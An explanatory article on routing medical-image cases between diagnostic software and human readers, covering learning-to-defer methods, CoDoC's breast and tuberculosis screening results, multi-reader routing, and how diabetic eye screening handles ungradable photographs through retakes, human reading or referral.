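Each training record for learning to defer contains the image, the true diagnosis and the human reader's answer. For each image, the software produces a diagnosis and a decision on whether to defer. The training program counts the software's error if the software keeps the case and the human's error if it defers. The program then adjusts the software to reduce the total error, while the human's answers stay fixed.

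Training the software together with its deferral rule lets it specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of patients and software that can separate healthy from diseased only with a straight line. The reader is always right about the larger group. Software trained alone looks for one line that suits both groups and probably separates neither well, whereas training it with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the reader and use its line on the smaller one. The benefit should be greatest when the software is simple or the data are scarce, since software that can already fit both groups gains less from specialising.

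Training makes many small changes to the software's internal numbers. Most of these changes alter no decision and so leave the number of errors the same, which makes errors hard to minimise directly. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it with unlimited data and fully flexible software leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule.

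Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as an extra answer. The software divides a total of 1 among "healthy", "diseased" and "defer". For each record, the loss is the negative logarithm of the share on the true diagnosis plus, if the reader was right, the negative logarithm of the share on "defer". The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the probability of each diagnosis and the reader's chance of being right. For patient B these are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 1.9. "Defer" therefore gets 47% and the likelier diagnosis gets 37%, so the system defers. For patient C, the likelier diagnosis gets 44% and "defer" gets 38%, so the software answers.

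Consistency is a weak guarantee for a hospital with a few hundred records, because it describes what happens with unlimited data. Simpler losses have sometimes done better in practice, as the chest X-ray test below shows.

### Adding deferral to finished software

Most hospitals cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because the manufacturer keeps its workings private or the regulator approved one fixed version. *Two-stage* methods leave the software unchanged and train only the deferral rule. In the simplest version, described by Madras and colleagues, a developer chooses two thresholds on the software's score so that the software and the reader together make as few errors as possible on past cases. This resembles the two-threshold rule, but the thresholds would change with a different reader.

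The software can no longer specialise in the cases the reader handles badly, but a clinic can replace the deferral rule without changing the approved product. Soen and colleagues also designed their two-stage method so that a user can change the share of deferred cases without retraining, which would help a clinic that loses a grader.

### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC, an early two-stage system for medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in Nature Medicine in July 2023, describes its design and tests. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, not the image itself. From these it estimates whether the clinician or the software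 does better at each score, and it defers cases to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. A setting controls how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity.

When the records contain few cancers, many pairs of thresholds fit them equally well, and some of those pairs will do badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing improved results with a small set of records but made almost no difference with large ones.

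The main test used the mammograms of 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each case and a third opinion may settle it. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
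| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The sensitivities look low partly because they include cancers found up to 39 months after screening, some of which may not have been visible at the time. When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it matched the existing service's sensitivity, had higher specificity and needed a third of the readings. The paper's summary reports a 25% fall in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

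Dvijotham and colleagues also call the single-reader arrangement more accurate than double reading. It recalled fewer healthy women, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Both arrangements used the same diagnostic software, but if every woman had a usable mammogram, about two-thirds would get a result with no human reading under the first and 85% under the second. That difference comes entirely from the deferral settings and the fallback path.

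In an American test that used another developer's software, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by over 3 percentage points.

In tuberculosis screening, a chest X-ray helps decide who needs a laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial AI products, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three products without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but required a human reading for about one in every three or four people. It brought no gain for the two most accurate products.

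The researchers then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two products. They allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted the rule to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still barely improved on the software alone. All five products did better than the radiologists, and for the best two, the software's score could not be used to identify the cases the radiologists would get right. A service can run the same check on its own records before paying for readers.

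### Whether to show the reader the software's opinion

The software's opinion helps human readers with some cases and misleads them on others. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, University of Oxford, September 2026) therefore describes a system that decides, when it defers a case, whether the reader sees that opinion. The system can keep the software's answer, defer to a reader working alone, or defer to a reader who also sees the software's opinion.

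Sun and colleagues trained a small routing program for finished diagnostic software. Their main data set, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists read with and without AI help. The study covers 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Different radiologists read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' answers into one artificial reader.

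The researchers repeated the experiment on two larger sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, which have real human readings but none made with AI help. They simulated both the software and the guided reader by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. The table gives the share of correct answers, counting each finding separately.

| Data set | Software alone | Reader alone | Reader with guidance | Best two-choice system | Best three-choice system |
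|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the three-choice system deferred 38.2% of cases and made about a third as many errors as the guided reader. The formal surrogate loss for learning to defer did worse than a simpler loss based on predicting separately whether each reader will be right. Its best accuracy was 94.4%, but fell to about 92% when the routing program also received the images.

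Guidance may explain less of this gain than it appears to from the table. The routing program reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. It must have sent every question about a given finding to the same place, so a clinic could replace it with a list showing where to send each of the 14 findings. In the simulated sets, the researchers put the guided reader's accuracy between the software's and the unaided reader's on nearly every finding, to resemble the real data. If the real data follow that pattern, a list that includes the guided reader could be only slightly better than one that doesn't. Most of the 5.5-point gain would then come from poor training of the two-choice system, which Sun and colleagues suspect overfitted the small data set.

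The 38.2% also appears to be a share of findings rather than patients. If a fixed list sends five of the 14 findings to a radiologist, a radiologist looks at every X-ray, and effective autonomy is zero. The study reports only overall accuracy, so it does not show how many diseased patients the system would miss.

CoDoC used recorded readings four years before the work that Sun and colleagues present as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. Their work adds readings that radiologists made with AI help.

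Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for such choices in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. For each reader, the system finds the advice that gives the lowest expected cost, including the fee for obtaining it and allowing for no advice at all, and then picks the reader with the lowest of these costs. Training the two choices with a product of two losses can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the first reader has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reader without advice, but one such loss picks the second reader, because it also penalises the first for the bad advice, which the best choice doesn't use. The paper's experiments did not involve medical images.

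### Several readers with limited time

The optimal rule extends easily to a team. The system should pick the reader most likely to be right on the case and defer if that reader is more likely to be right than the software. Training such a system is harder. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate a separate "defer" answer for each reader shrinks the share given to each diagnosis. With ten readers who are each right 90% of the time, the diagnosis probabilities and the readers' accuracies add up to 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, so a diagnosis with a probability of 70% gets a share of only 7%. The options stay in the correct order, but each record on which many readers were right has a much larger effect on training, and the diagnostic part may learn badly.

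One remedy rewards only the highest-scoring reader among those who were right, but this lowers the others' scores, so a specialist who is excellent on a rare condition may never receive a case. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each reader's chance of being right separately from the diagnosis.

A rule for a real clinic also has to deal with absent and overworked readers. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, built a routing program for glaucoma with 12 possible readers. The diagnostic software is fixed. The program uses its output, measures of image quality and of how unusual the image is, and two measurements of the optic nerve. It first decides whether to defer and then to whom, under three constraints:

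- An availability list gives absent readers a probability of zero. If nobody is available, the software's answer stands.
- A training penalty applies when the average share of deferred cases exceeds a chosen budget.
- Further penalties apply when too much of the work goes to a few readers.

The constraints matter because training for accuracy alone does nothing to limit readers' workload. When the training objective penalized only diagnostic errors, the program deferred 96% of cases. A competing method sent 88% of its deferred cases to one person, while Zhan's program sent its busiest reader 25%. The gains in accuracy also shrank as more cases were deferred. Accuracy was 89.7% with about 20% of cases deferred, 94.2% with 34%, and 94.7% with 48%.

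The rule for absent readers calls for caution because it increases the program's effective autonomy when nobody is there to catch an error. A case that the program would defer at noon gets an automatic result at midnight. A clinic could instead hold such cases until morning. The budget limits only an average, so it does not protect readers on a day when many difficult cases arrive.

Zhan trained the diagnostic software on a Chinese collection of eye photographs and tested the program on 899 images from China, India and Singapore. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the software alone to 96.0% with routing, while the program deferred 43.7% of cases. The share that the software decided by itself varied greatly:

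| Collection | Accuracy of software alone | Accuracy with routing | Share decided by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUGE (China) | 88.2% | 97.5% | 75.5% |
| CHAKSU (India) | 73.2% | 95.8% | 50.9% |
| ORIGA (Singapore) | 49.1% | 92.6% | 20.2% |

The same software with the same routing program therefore decided almost four times as large a share of cases on its own in one collection as in another. The routing prevented many errors where the software worked badly, but a clinic that hired enough readers for the Chinese deferral rate would have needed over three times as many readers for the Singaporean rate.

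Routing raised accuracy but lowered sensitivity from 93.2% to 88.7%. False alarms fell from 211 to 21, while missed glaucoma cases rose from 9 to 15. Zhan set the penalty at 2 for a miss and 1.5 for a false alarm, so this counts as a large improvement. With the penalties of 100, 4 and 1 used earlier, the routed system would do worse, with a total penalty of 1,977 against 1,744 for the software alone. A program trained with those penalties would have routed cases differently, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on the penalties chosen.

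Only the Indian collection contains real diagnostic decisions by eye doctors. For the Chinese images, Zhan generated the readers' answers from their measurements of the optic nerve and the true diagnosis. For the Singaporean images, the answers came from similar photographs with the same true diagnosis. The largest gain in the table was therefore measured with artificial readers. On the Indian images, routing also reduced sensitivity, from 92.2% to 84.3%.

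### The records a deferral rule needs

All these methods need human decisions and true diagnoses for the same cases. A screening programme with double reading routinely collects the decisions, though it may wait years to learn who had cancer. Elsewhere such records are rare, and Sun and colleagues found only one suitable public data set for their question. A clinic also collects fewer of these records once it uses a deferral rule, because no human reads the cases the software keeps. To update the rule later, the clinic has to send some of those cases to human readers.

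When there are few diseased cases, the records give only a rough estimate of a reader's sensitivity. CoDoC's smaller American test had 26 cancers for tuning. If a reader found 21 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 91%, and the earlier calculation showed how much that figure changes the best thresholds. The rule also needs a separate estimate for each range of scores, so each estimate is based on even fewer cancers.

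Pooling the records of several readers gives more data but can mislead. Suppose one reader is right on 90% of cases like patient B's and another on 60%. The pooled figure is 75%, so a rule that compares only accuracy would defer these cases if the software is right on 70% of them, even when the weaker reader is on duty. In the English data, though, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions were not used to train it. Those readers all worked in one national programme, and the test used decisions they had already made, so it could not show whether readers would change over time or respond differently to a queue of deferred cases.

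The software and the reader may each do better or worse on a new group of patients, which can change how they compare. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with software that had not been trained on the American population in question. They first retuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer. CoDoC then had 6.9 points higher sensitivity than the local readers, or 3.2 points higher specificity at another setting, with 55% fewer readings. This supports retuning the rule at each site, but it does not show that a rule from one site will work unchanged at another.

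None of these works reports a learned deferral rule in routine clinical use. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the CoDoC research as purely theoretical, with historical data and no trial in a real clinic. Sun and colleagues also used historical data, as did Zhan. A service has much less need for readers' records if the software closes only the clearly normal scans and sends all the others to people, but the service still has to know how often the software misses disease in the scans it closes.

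## Ungradable eye photographs: retake, refer or ask a human reader

Eye clinics that screen people with diabetes route failed photographs by much simpler rules than the learned ones above, but they have years of experience with real patients. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, in 2018. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, and a 2026 review in Retinal Physician lists two more cleared systems, EyeArt and Aeye-DS. Between them, clinics that use or test such software have tried retaking the photograph, referring the patient and asking a human reader. Photographs failed in anywhere from under 1% of eyes to more than a third of visits.

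### The capture loop

A retake is the easiest option when it works, because the patient is still in the chair. If the photographs fail the software's quality check, it prompts the operator to take new ones. The operator can first clean the lens, realign the camera, darken the room or wait for the pupil to widen, and can keep trying until the photographs pass or the attempts reach the clinic's limit.

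Dow, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied this loop at seven clinics affiliated with Stanford University, where medical assistants used IDx-DR at 1,222 screening visits. Patients first sat in a dark room for two minutes to let their pupils widen naturally. The assistant then took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. If the software found any of the four inadequate, it rejected all four. Assistants could repeat the photographs up to four times before recording the visit as ungradable.

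More patients fail when all four pictures must be good. If each picture had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, only 66% of patients (0.9⁴) would have a complete set. The drop is smaller in practice because failures tend to occur together, as when a narrow pupil spoils every picture of that eye. Still, a published failure rate per image cannot be compared with one per patient.

Each further retake also gives fewer people a usable picture. Suppose 100 patients fail at first, 60 of them for a cause that each retake has an even chance of overcoming and 40 because of a dense cataract, which no retake can overcome. The first retake gives 30 patients a usable picture, the second 15, the third 7 or 8 and the fourth about 4. For the fourth retake, staff have to photograph 47 or 48 people, 40 of whom have a cataract.

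Drops that widen the pupil raise the chance of a gradable photograph far more than a fourth attempt does. The Stanford clinics did not use them, and the software graded 776 of 1,222 visits (63.5%). The paper's abstract gives this figure as both 62.5% and 63.5%, but only the higher one fits the counts. In the trial that led to the system's clearance, staff dilated the pupils of patients whose first images failed, and the software could grade 96.1% of participants. Trial staff and patients differ from ordinary ones, so the drops may not explain the whole 33-point gap, but they probably explain a lot of it. Dow and colleagues note that primary care clinics may be unable to offer the drops because of possible adverse effects, rules on who may give drugs, and the time needed to monitor dilated patients. Better training in photography raised the share of gradable visits to over 70% in the Stanford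 clinics' second year with the software.

Improving the room and equipment can also make more images gradable. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes screening in the Indian state of Punjab, where uncontrolled lighting and power failures had made 26% of images ungradable. After the team sealed windows to make darkrooms, adjusted the seating and reinforced the equipment, 95.6% of images were gradable.

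The best evidence on cameras comes from a US Indian Health Service programme in which human readers, not AI, graded the photographs. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Bursell, Fonda and colleagues, 2018) analysed 53,998 of its patients. Images were ungradable for 18.8% of patients photographed with an ordinary flash camera, against 2.7% with a laser scanner that captures a much wider field. The clinics did not assign cameras at random, and the scanners arrived later as upgrades, so some of the difference may come from more experienced operators. The programme kept both because the flash camera costs less and is easier to transport. Ungradable images were also more common in older patients, affecting 6.8% of those under 50 and 31.8% of those aged 70 or over, so a clinic with many elderly patients will need its fallback path far more often than its supplier's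 average suggests.

### Retakes and referrals in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. A specialist's reading took up to ten weeks, while Google's software could give a result in about ten minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) interviewed nurses and made observations at eleven Thai clinics that used the software.

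The software had been trained on high-quality images, but the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Datamation reported that 20% of images were rejected and that slow internet connections added to the problem, since the clinics had to upload every picture. A retake that takes a minute in a quiet practice can take much longer when the upload stalls, and it is harder to fit in when many patients are waiting.

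At first, the study protocol sent every patient with an ungradable image to an eye specialist. For many that meant a long journey and a lost day's work, sometimes because of a photograph that a nurse thought was readable. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, a report on the research, describes frustration, rescheduled appointments and nurses who discouraged patients from taking part because a referral would be a hardship. Default referral, meant as the cautious choice, therefore put people off being screened at all, and the failure rate doesn't include those who stay away.

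According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team then changed the referral process so that a specialist would first review ungradable images, to spare patients needless travel. The software stayed the same, but patients it had been referring automatically now waited for a specialist's judgement.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a later and larger Thai study, covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system referred 31.5% of them, but this figure combines diabetic eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people were referred only because their photographs were ungradable. Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. If that range reflects differences between clinics, they would need quite different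 numbers of human readers. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the system had no autonomy in practice.

### What a human reader can recover

At Stanford, a retina specialist looked at nearly all the photographs that IDx-DR had rejected and could interpret 88.1% of them. The specialist could interpret the photographs from 93.1% of all visits, compared with 63.5% for the software. Part of the difference arose because the software rejected a whole set of four photographs if one was poor, while the specialist could use the other three. The specialist could also adjust brightness and contrast.

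With the specialist's help, the share of visits with a diagnosis rose to 95.6% according to the paper's abstract, but to 91.6% according to its main text. The difference seems to come from using different readers. If the software grades 63.5% of visits and a reader recovers 88.1% of the rest, the total is 95.7%. But when a panel of three specialists reviewed a sample of the rejected visits, they agreed that only 77.7% were interpretable, which would make the total 91.9%. A clinic that copies this arrangement could therefore expect a diagnosis in about 92% to 96% of visits, depending on how strict its readers are.

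Readers differ a good deal in how strictly they judge whether a photograph is gradable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues, 2019) compared three professionals' readings of the same 100 cases. The retina specialist found 3% ungradable, the optometrist 17% and the general ophthalmologist 27%. Ten cases appeared twice without the readers' knowledge, and the general ophthalmologist judged gradability the same way both times in only six. A clinic's ungradable rate can therefore change ninefold depending on who reads the photographs, though with one reader of each type, the study cannot show whether specialists in general are more willing to read poor pictures. The stricter readers missed none of the serious diabetic disease that the retina specialist found, but they would have referred many more patients.

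Specialists who are willing to interpret a photograph may still misread it. Dow and colleagues compared remote readings with in-person examinations and found that the remote specialists had detected 69.5% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR had detected 95.5% of those whose images it accepted. The samples were small, with roughly 23 diseased patients in one comparison and 22 in the other. Most patients came for the examination because their screening result was positive or missing, which probably makes the software look better than it is. Still, if specialists miss three in ten cases across photographs in general, they are unlikely to do better on the ones the software rejected. The rise from 63.5% to 95.6% is in the share of photographs that somebody was prepared to interpret, and some of those interpretations will have falsely reassured patients.

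### Counting a failure as a positive

Many evaluations put ungradable images and positive results in one group. When researchers ran EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from three English programmes, they also counted an episode as positive if the software could not assess it, because a person would have to look at it. The positive group came to 15,091 episodes, about half the total.

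Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues kept this convention in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), which compared eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. A positive result could mean signs of retinopathy, an unassessable image or a technical failure. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* describes Scotland's long-established software, which also sorts patients into two groups: gradable with no retinopathy, or in need of manual grading.

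The convention is sensible for measuring how many cases leave the human queue, but it doesn't show what happens to a failed image next. In England, a positive result goes to a human grader, so a failed image leads to deferral. The patient goes for an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light for looking directly into the eye, only if the grader can't read the image either. A family practice that used the same label but had no graders would send the patient straight to a specialist, which is default referral. It would need far more appointments, even with the same software and positive rate.

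At Stanford, the software graded 776 visits, finding disease in about 147 and clearing the other 629. It could not grade another 446. The table compares the results of two rules for those 446 visits to show how much the choice matters.

| Rule for the 446 ungradable visits | Cleared with no human reading | Referred with no human reading | Specialist readings | Eye clinic appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
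| Refer them all | 51% | 49% | 0 | 593 |
| Have a specialist read them | 51% | 12% | 446 | 200 to 250, plus any disease the specialist finds |

Under default referral, the software clears or refers every patient alone, so the two shares of effective autonomy add up to 100%. However, three-quarters of the eye clinic's appointments go to patients whose photographs were ungradable. Sending those photographs to a human reader instead lowers the total to 63% and cuts the appointments by more than half. The software alone clears 51% of patients under either rule, because neither improves the photographs, though pupil-dilating drops might.

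### Whether referred patients turn up

A companion study at Stanford compared how many patients followed up on a referral under AI, human reading and a hybrid of the two. The AI workflow returned results within 48 hours, while the other two took up to seven days, according to the manufacturer's summary, Digital Diagnostics' *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, reports that 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) followed up within three months under AI, against 14 of 117 (12%) under human reading.

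The difference is large, but speed may not be the only reason for it. The programme began in September 2019 and the clinics relied on human readers for the first 18 months, then used AI. Those 18 months included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals.

A randomised trial in Rwanda avoids this problem. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that, among 275 patients whom the software marked for referral, 51.5% of those told immediately went to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of those told later, after human grading. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes an American trial with young people in which 64% of those with abnormal results from software at the diabetes clinic went on to see an eye-care provider, compared with 22% of the group given an ordinary referral and education. The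 Rwandan gap of 12 percentage points is probably the better guide to how much a delay reduces attendance, because all the patients compared had the same kind of result.

Even prompt results may not be enough to get referred patients to an ophthalmologist. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues could confirm a visit for only 9 of 64 referred patients (14%). The true share may be higher, because they reached only 28 by telephone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest, and faster results would not have removed that conflict.

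Whether human reading or default referral finds more disease can depend on how many invited patients attend. Take 100 patients with ungradable images, 6 of whom have disease that needs treatment, and a reader who performs like the Stanford specialists. Default referral invites all 100. The reader would leave about 18 to invite: 12 whose pictures remain ungradable, 4 correctly identified as diseased and 2 or 3 false alarms. These 18 would include 4 or 5 of the 6 diseased patients. If 35% of those invited attend under either approach, default referral finds about 2.1 cases and human reading about 1.5. But a nurse can telephone 18 people far more easily than 100, and if attendance among the 18 passes 48% while attendance under default referral stays at 35%, human reading finds more disease and offers about 18 appointments instead of 100.

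### How much disease ungradable eyes hold

The 6% in that example is a guess based on conflicting evidence. Some studies suggest that patients with ungradable images are no more likely than others to have retinopathy, but according to one widely repeated figure, half of them have a serious eye problem.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Scotland. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable and who had no slit-lamp result on record. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% were ungradable again. Of those who got a result the second time, 13.9% had retinopathy, compared with 19.3% of people whose first photographs were gradable. The true rate is uncertain because some people were ungradable twice. If all of them had retinopathy,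 the rate would be 38% of the whole group.

In the Indian Health Service programme, Bursell and colleagues looked up the medical records of 799 patients who had a full examination within a year of an ungradable result. The table shows their figures alongside the Scottish ones. The figure for sight-threatening disease is a range because some patients may have had two of the conditions that count towards it.

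| Programme | Disease counted | After an ungradable result | With gradable photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Any retinopathy | 13.9% of those graded next time | 19.3% |
| Indian Health Service | Any retinopathy | about 34% | 20.0% |
| Indian Health Service | Sight-threatening disease | 3.2% to 6.1% | 4.2% |

Bursell and colleagues concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common after an ungradable result, although milder disease might be. That is a fair reading, but the records for 24% of the 799 mentioned retinopathy without grading its severity, and some of those cases could have been serious.

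Liu and colleagues' urban study cites earlier work for the statement that 50% of patients with ungradable images have significant ocular pathology. "Ocular pathology" covers much more than diabetic damage, including cataract, which is itself a leading cause of ungradable photographs. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which 44.2% of everyone screened had some non-diabetic eye disease, so 50% is not very remarkable.

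Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how long the patients had had diabetes. Everyone in the Scottish study had recently been diagnosed, and retinopathy takes years to develop. The American patients ranged from new diagnoses to people with decades of diabetes, and those with ungradable images had generally had it for longer. This can account for most of the apparent excess. Among American patients with gradable images, sight-threatening disease affected 1.3% of those diagnosed within the past year and 9.3% of those diagnosed more than ten years earlier. If patients with ungradable images had the same risk as others with equally long diabetes, 5.7% of them would have sight-threatening disease, which is near the top of the observed range. An ungradable photograph therefore adds little information about risk once a clinic knows how long the patient has had diabetes.

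With the costs used earlier, a clinic without graders should refer any patient with an ungradable photograph whose risk exceeds 3.8%. A patient diagnosed with diabetes last year is well below that threshold and could reasonably return for another photograph in a few months, while a patient who has had diabetes for 15 years should see a specialist now. Anyone who reports a sudden change in vision should also see a specialist now, however recent the diagnosis, because the change may mean bleeding inside the eye.

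All these patients had images that a person could not grade. Software usually rejects many more patients' images, but a specialist can read most of the extra ones, so the extra patients' risk is probably closer to that of the whole screening population. Dow and colleagues found more than mild retinopathy in 3 of 35 eyes (8.6%) that neither the software nor the specialist could grade. With so few eyes, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 23%.

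### Software that rejects too little

None of the three fallback paths helps a patient whose bad photograph the software accepts. After the improvements in Punjab, Duggal and colleagues ran their chosen software on 686 eyes, and it accepted 682 (over 99%). Human graders judged 50 of the 686 ungradable (7.3%), and 21 of those 50 had a cataract. The software rejected 4 of the 50, and none of the 21 with a cataract. The acceptance rate is a success in terms of coverage, and a supplier could advertise it as one.

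Duggal and colleagues report that the software detected retinopathy with a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but these two figures are almost certainly swapped. The software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so its sensitivity cannot have been higher than 66%. If the figures are swapped, the software missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy while rarely classing a photograph as ungradable.

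Software used in Dominica shows how this can happen by design. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) explains that the software prompts the operator to retake a poor picture but has no "ungradable" result, so it grades every image regardless of quality. The researchers ran it after the clinics had finished, when nobody could retake a picture. Their counts imply that it graded 20 of the 52 patients whom the human grader had found ungradable in both eyes as not needing referral. In live use, retakes would have helped some of them. The result still shows what to expect when a hurried operator ignores the prompt, or when a patient's cataract makes every retake equally poor.

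The London comparison suggests that such differences are common. Human graders found about 5,600 of the visits ungradable. We can estimate from the detection rates that Rudnicka and colleagues give with and without these visits that EyeArt flagged about 96% of them and a system called MONA fewer than 40%. The other six systems fell in between. MONA also left the fewest cases for human graders, 23% of all visits against 48% for EyeArt, so a buyer interested mainly in saving work would rank it first. If all of England resembled north-east London, a national programme that screened 2.2 million people a year with MONA would remove from the grading queue about 39,000 people a year whose photographs a human would have called ungradable.

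The software may have been right about some of these images. Human verdicts on gradability are unreliable, as the three readers in the urban study showed, and a program may pick up detail in a dark picture that a person cannot. But nobody has shown that it was right, and one would expect a result of "no disease visible" from a picture too poor to show disease. To find out, a buyer could collect photographs that several readers agree are ungradable, and the results of the patients' later examinations, and count how many of the diseased patients the software clears.

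A vision chart offers some protection in the meantime, because cataract and bleeding often reduce eyesight. Rudnicka and colleagues tested a rule that also flagged anyone who could see no better than 6/12, which means reading at 6 metres what a person with normal sight can read at 12. The lowest detection rate among the eight systems rose from 84% to 87%. But more visits needed human grading, with the smallest share flagged by any system rising from 23% to 35%.

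### Matching the path to the clinic

Retakes suit a clinic where photographs fail mainly because of the room, the operator or narrow pupils. A manager can check this by recording the cause of the first hundred failures. If most patients are under 60 and the room has a window, a blind may prevent more failures than any change to the software. If nurses are allowed to give drops, dilation after one or two failed attempts should come before any human reading, because it is the only remedy here that lets the software grade the patient's photographs the same day. The clinic has to allow time for dilation and plan for patients who drove themselves, since their vision will be blurred afterwards. One retake is enough in a clinic where cataracts cause most failures.

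Human reading is worth paying for when the software rejects many pictures that people can read. A grader can check this by looking at the same hundred failures. At Stanford, 88 of every 100 would have been readable, but if the software were about as tolerant as the human reader, almost none would be. The case for human reading is stronger where distances are long, as in Thailand, or appointments are scarce, and weaker where readers are slow. A reading that comes back while the patient is still in the building keeps the advantage of an immediate result, but if it takes a week, some of the patients it was meant to help may be lost.

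Default referral works best where few patients need it and nearly all of them will go. A programme that dilates pupils, has an ungradable rate of around 3% and runs its own slit-lamp clinic can easily examine every patient whose photographs can't be graded. Default referral also suits patients who would need an examination anyway, such as those with a visible cataract or long-standing diabetes. It is a poor choice for a rural clinic that fails to photograph a third of its patients and is a day's travel from the nearest ophthalmologist, although such a clinic is also the least likely to have a grader. It would do better to spend money first on a dark room for taking photographs and on the camera.

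## Letting software close only the clearly normal cases

Eye-screening software usually clears some patients and refers others. A more cautious design allows it to clear patients but not refer them. The software reports the lowest-scoring cases as normal, and people read all the rest, including those with no score.

The software clears patients who score below a single threshold and sends the rest to human readers. Its effective autonomy is therefore zero for referral and, for clearance, equals the share of all patients who score below the threshold. The design suits work in which most results are normal, because readers would otherwise spend most of their time on healthy people. Its weakness is that nobody reviews cleared cases, so a mistake is discovered only when the patient develops symptoms or returns for the next test.

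Laboratories have long used versions of this design. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap as a first screener of cervical smears. The machine ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and a laboratory could file up to a quarter of them, those ranked lowest, without anyone looking at them. Blood laboratories release many routine results automatically, which is called *autoverification*. Their computers typically check that the value lies within set limits, that the analyser has reported no fault, and that the result has not changed sharply since the patient's last test. The last check uses the patient's history, whereas AutoPap used only the slide. Researchers disagree about whether imaging software also needs the patient's history.

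### Choosing how many mammograms to leave unread

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and a conference settles any case that either finds suspicious. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated giving one of the two readers software that cleared exams scoring below a lower threshold, issued a warning about those above an upper one, and left the rest to the radiologist.

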